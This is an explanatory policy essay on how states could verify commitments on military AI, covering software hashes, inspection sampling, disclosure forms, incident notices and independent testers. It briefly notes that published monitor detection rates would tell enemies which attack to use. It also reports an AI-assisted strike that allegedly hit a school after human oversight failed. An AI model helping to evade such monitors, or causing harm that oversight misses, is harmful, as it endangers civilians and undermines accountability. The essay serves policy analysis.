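Some arms treaties have allowed stronger checks. Until February 2026, New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The two governments exchanged data on their forces, and each could carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year. An inspector could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Adding more warheads later would have required people, vehicles and equipment that the other side had some chance of noticing.

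A drone can receive a new recognition model overnight without any visible change. A cryptographic hash can partly solve this problem. It is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A state could give inspectors the hash of the version it had tested, and they could compare it with the hash of the software on drones in service without reading the software.

Inspectors would have to check a fair number of drones. If 50 drones in a fleet of 1,000 carry an untested version of the software, inspectors who check 20 at random have about a 35% chance of missing all 50. If they check 60, the chance falls to about 4%. The owner could still update the whole fleet after the inspectors left. A matching hash would also show only that the software was the tested version, not that the tests were any good.

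Outside observers sometimes cannot be sure whether a country has fielded a weapon. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project commissioned by the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes a Brookings report which concluded that outsiders could not assess "with high confidence" whether, when or to what extent China had fielded its more autonomous weapons. Analysts who cannot tell whether a weapon is in service have little chance of finding out how anyone tested its failure detector.

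Romansky (2025) argues in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* that many AI models are opaque even to their developers, and that this opacity, together with the models' possible military importance, encourages states to be more secretive about what they have. Rivals then find it harder to judge each other's capabilities. Romansky, who coordinates the Global Commission on REAIM, also notes that the private sector leads much of the work. Companies therefore hold some of the evidence, but they did not endorse the commitments on any state's behalf.

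Publishing test results can also do direct harm. Sateesan and Dushku's monitor, for example, caught far more attacks by one method than by another. An army that published such figures for a monitor on its own drones would be telling the enemy which method to use. The more precisely a government describes a weakness, the more it helps attackers as well as conscientious allies.

This argument justifies less secrecy than governments usually claim. An enemy gains a lot from knowing that a particular monitor misses a particular pattern, but very little from knowing that an army has tested 30 of its 40 AI systems against a team simulating the enemy. Outsiders could still use that count to ask about the other ten.

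### Steps short of inspection

Several proposals try to give outsiders more information without revealing weaknesses.

| Step | What it could show | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard disclosure form | Whether a state requires hostile testing, who does it and how many systems have had it | Whether the answers are true and the tests were hard |
| National plan, reviewed at each summit | Whether a state met the targets it set itself | Whether the targets were worth meeting |
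| Incident notices | Some failures in service, and what the state changed afterwards | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |
| Independent testers with security clearance | Whether a given version passed a given standard | Performance against new attacks and after later updates |

A disclosure form would define "appropriate information". Officials could use it to report whether testers know how the safeguards work, whether they belong to the team that built the system, and whether they repeat the tests after each major update. They could answer yes or no for each system, or give a total for all systems, without naming any of them. The form would have to define its terms carefully. Carnegie Council (2024) observed around the Seoul summit that governments disagreed about what "responsible AI" means, so if the form asked only whether a government's AI was "responsible", each government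 would answer yes by its own definition.

*Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (Teeratanabodee, 2023) proposed something similar for REAIM soon after the first summit. Each participating state would have drawn up a roadmap towards responsible military AI, and the second summit would have followed up on its progress. The Blueprint contains no such arrangement. The proposal would have required few resources and let even a small state with few systems show that it had done something. But governments would have written their own targets and could have chosen easy ones.

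Incident notices would provide evidence about systems in service rather than about policies. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a case where one might have helped. An American strike hit a school in Iran, allegedly because of out-of-date data, after an AI algorithm had reportedly identified the target and human oversight had failed to catch the error. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a potential war crime. Outside investigators can establish what the missile hit, but they would need records that the United States holds to learn what the software recommended and what the operators saw.

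A state could send notice of a fault to other endorsing states in confidence, or publish it after engineers had time to fix the fault. If a malfunctioning drone crossed a border, a notice might also calm the crisis, if the neighbouring state believed it. Paragraph 23 of the Pathways suggests crisis-communication arrangements that could be used to send such a notice.

Counting reported incidents would be a poor way to compare armed forces. Suppose that enemies deceive the drones of two armies 20 times each. The first army has good detectors, catches 15 of the deceptions and reports them all. The second has worse detectors, so it catches and reports only two, and its record looks far better. Any scheme that punished states for reporting incidents would therefore reward those that did not look for them.

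Independent testers could examine the system. They might come from a national agency outside the project, or from an ally with an existing agreement on secret information. They would see the test data but publish only a short certificate with the date, the standard and perhaps the hash of the tested version. Cole and Wilkinson want the British government to invest in "mandatory testing and transparency around implementation". Requiring these tests and certificates could provide both, if the testers were free to fail a system that ministers badly wanted. Allies might trust such a certificate, but a rival would have less reason to. If the certificate listed the attacks the testers had tried, an enemy could also work out which ones they had not.

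Drawing on the European Union's AI Act, Romansky recommends investing in an oversight body that works through information. The Act exempts military systems, so a similar body for military AI would need new agreement from governments. The body could collect the forms and notices and report who had sent none. Even this would improve on the Declaration, which makes nobody responsible for tracking missing submissions.

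### Do norms that nobody can verify change anything?

Supporters of the four texts argue that verification is the wrong test for such new norms. Steene and Jenks write that under measure A, endorsement also "entails work" to make armed forces put the measures into practice. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, a text from the UN's disarmament research institute republished by TRANSCEND Media Service, credits REAIM and the Declaration with raising awareness and serving as "incubators for policy action". It presents the first UN resolution on military AI as building on that awareness. The institute advised on REAIM, so it is not neutral, but the sequence of events supports its account, since the Netherlands and South Korea took ideas from the Seoul summit to the General Assembly within weeks.

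Written policy can also change behaviour without outside inspectors. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that its directive led several organisations to update their internal rules and helped suppliers understand its requirements. This is the ministry's assessment of its own work, but the effect is plausible because a company that expects questions about poisoned data has a reason to prepare answers. A ready list of measures also saves time for a government with little expertise, and even Japan, a technically advanced state, chose to reprint the Declaration's list in its guideline.

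Critics reply that documents are easy to produce and that nobody has shown an effect on the systems themselves. Teeratanabodee recognised the Call as a significant effort but argued that merely inviting states to develop strategies might be too weak for so urgent a subject, and that the states should have set "concrete and trackable" proposals. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which hosted the second summit, described the Blueprint as a "declarative document". The criticism is stronger because the Declaration's meetings ended when its sponsor lost interest, and the other endorsing states had no procedure for objecting.

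The supporters are right that the texts have influenced policy, at least in Japan and at the United Nations. They also claim that better policy has produced more robust systems. This may be true, but outside observers cannot confirm it while governments publish only policy. Critics cannot show the opposite either, because secret test programmes may have improved.

Binding rules, which many critics also want, would help less with this problem than those critics may expect. If a treaty required "appropriate safeguards", outsiders would still be unable to tell whether a drone had any. If states promised to report every two years how many systems had faced hostile testing, everyone would know when a report was late, even if the promise was non-binding.
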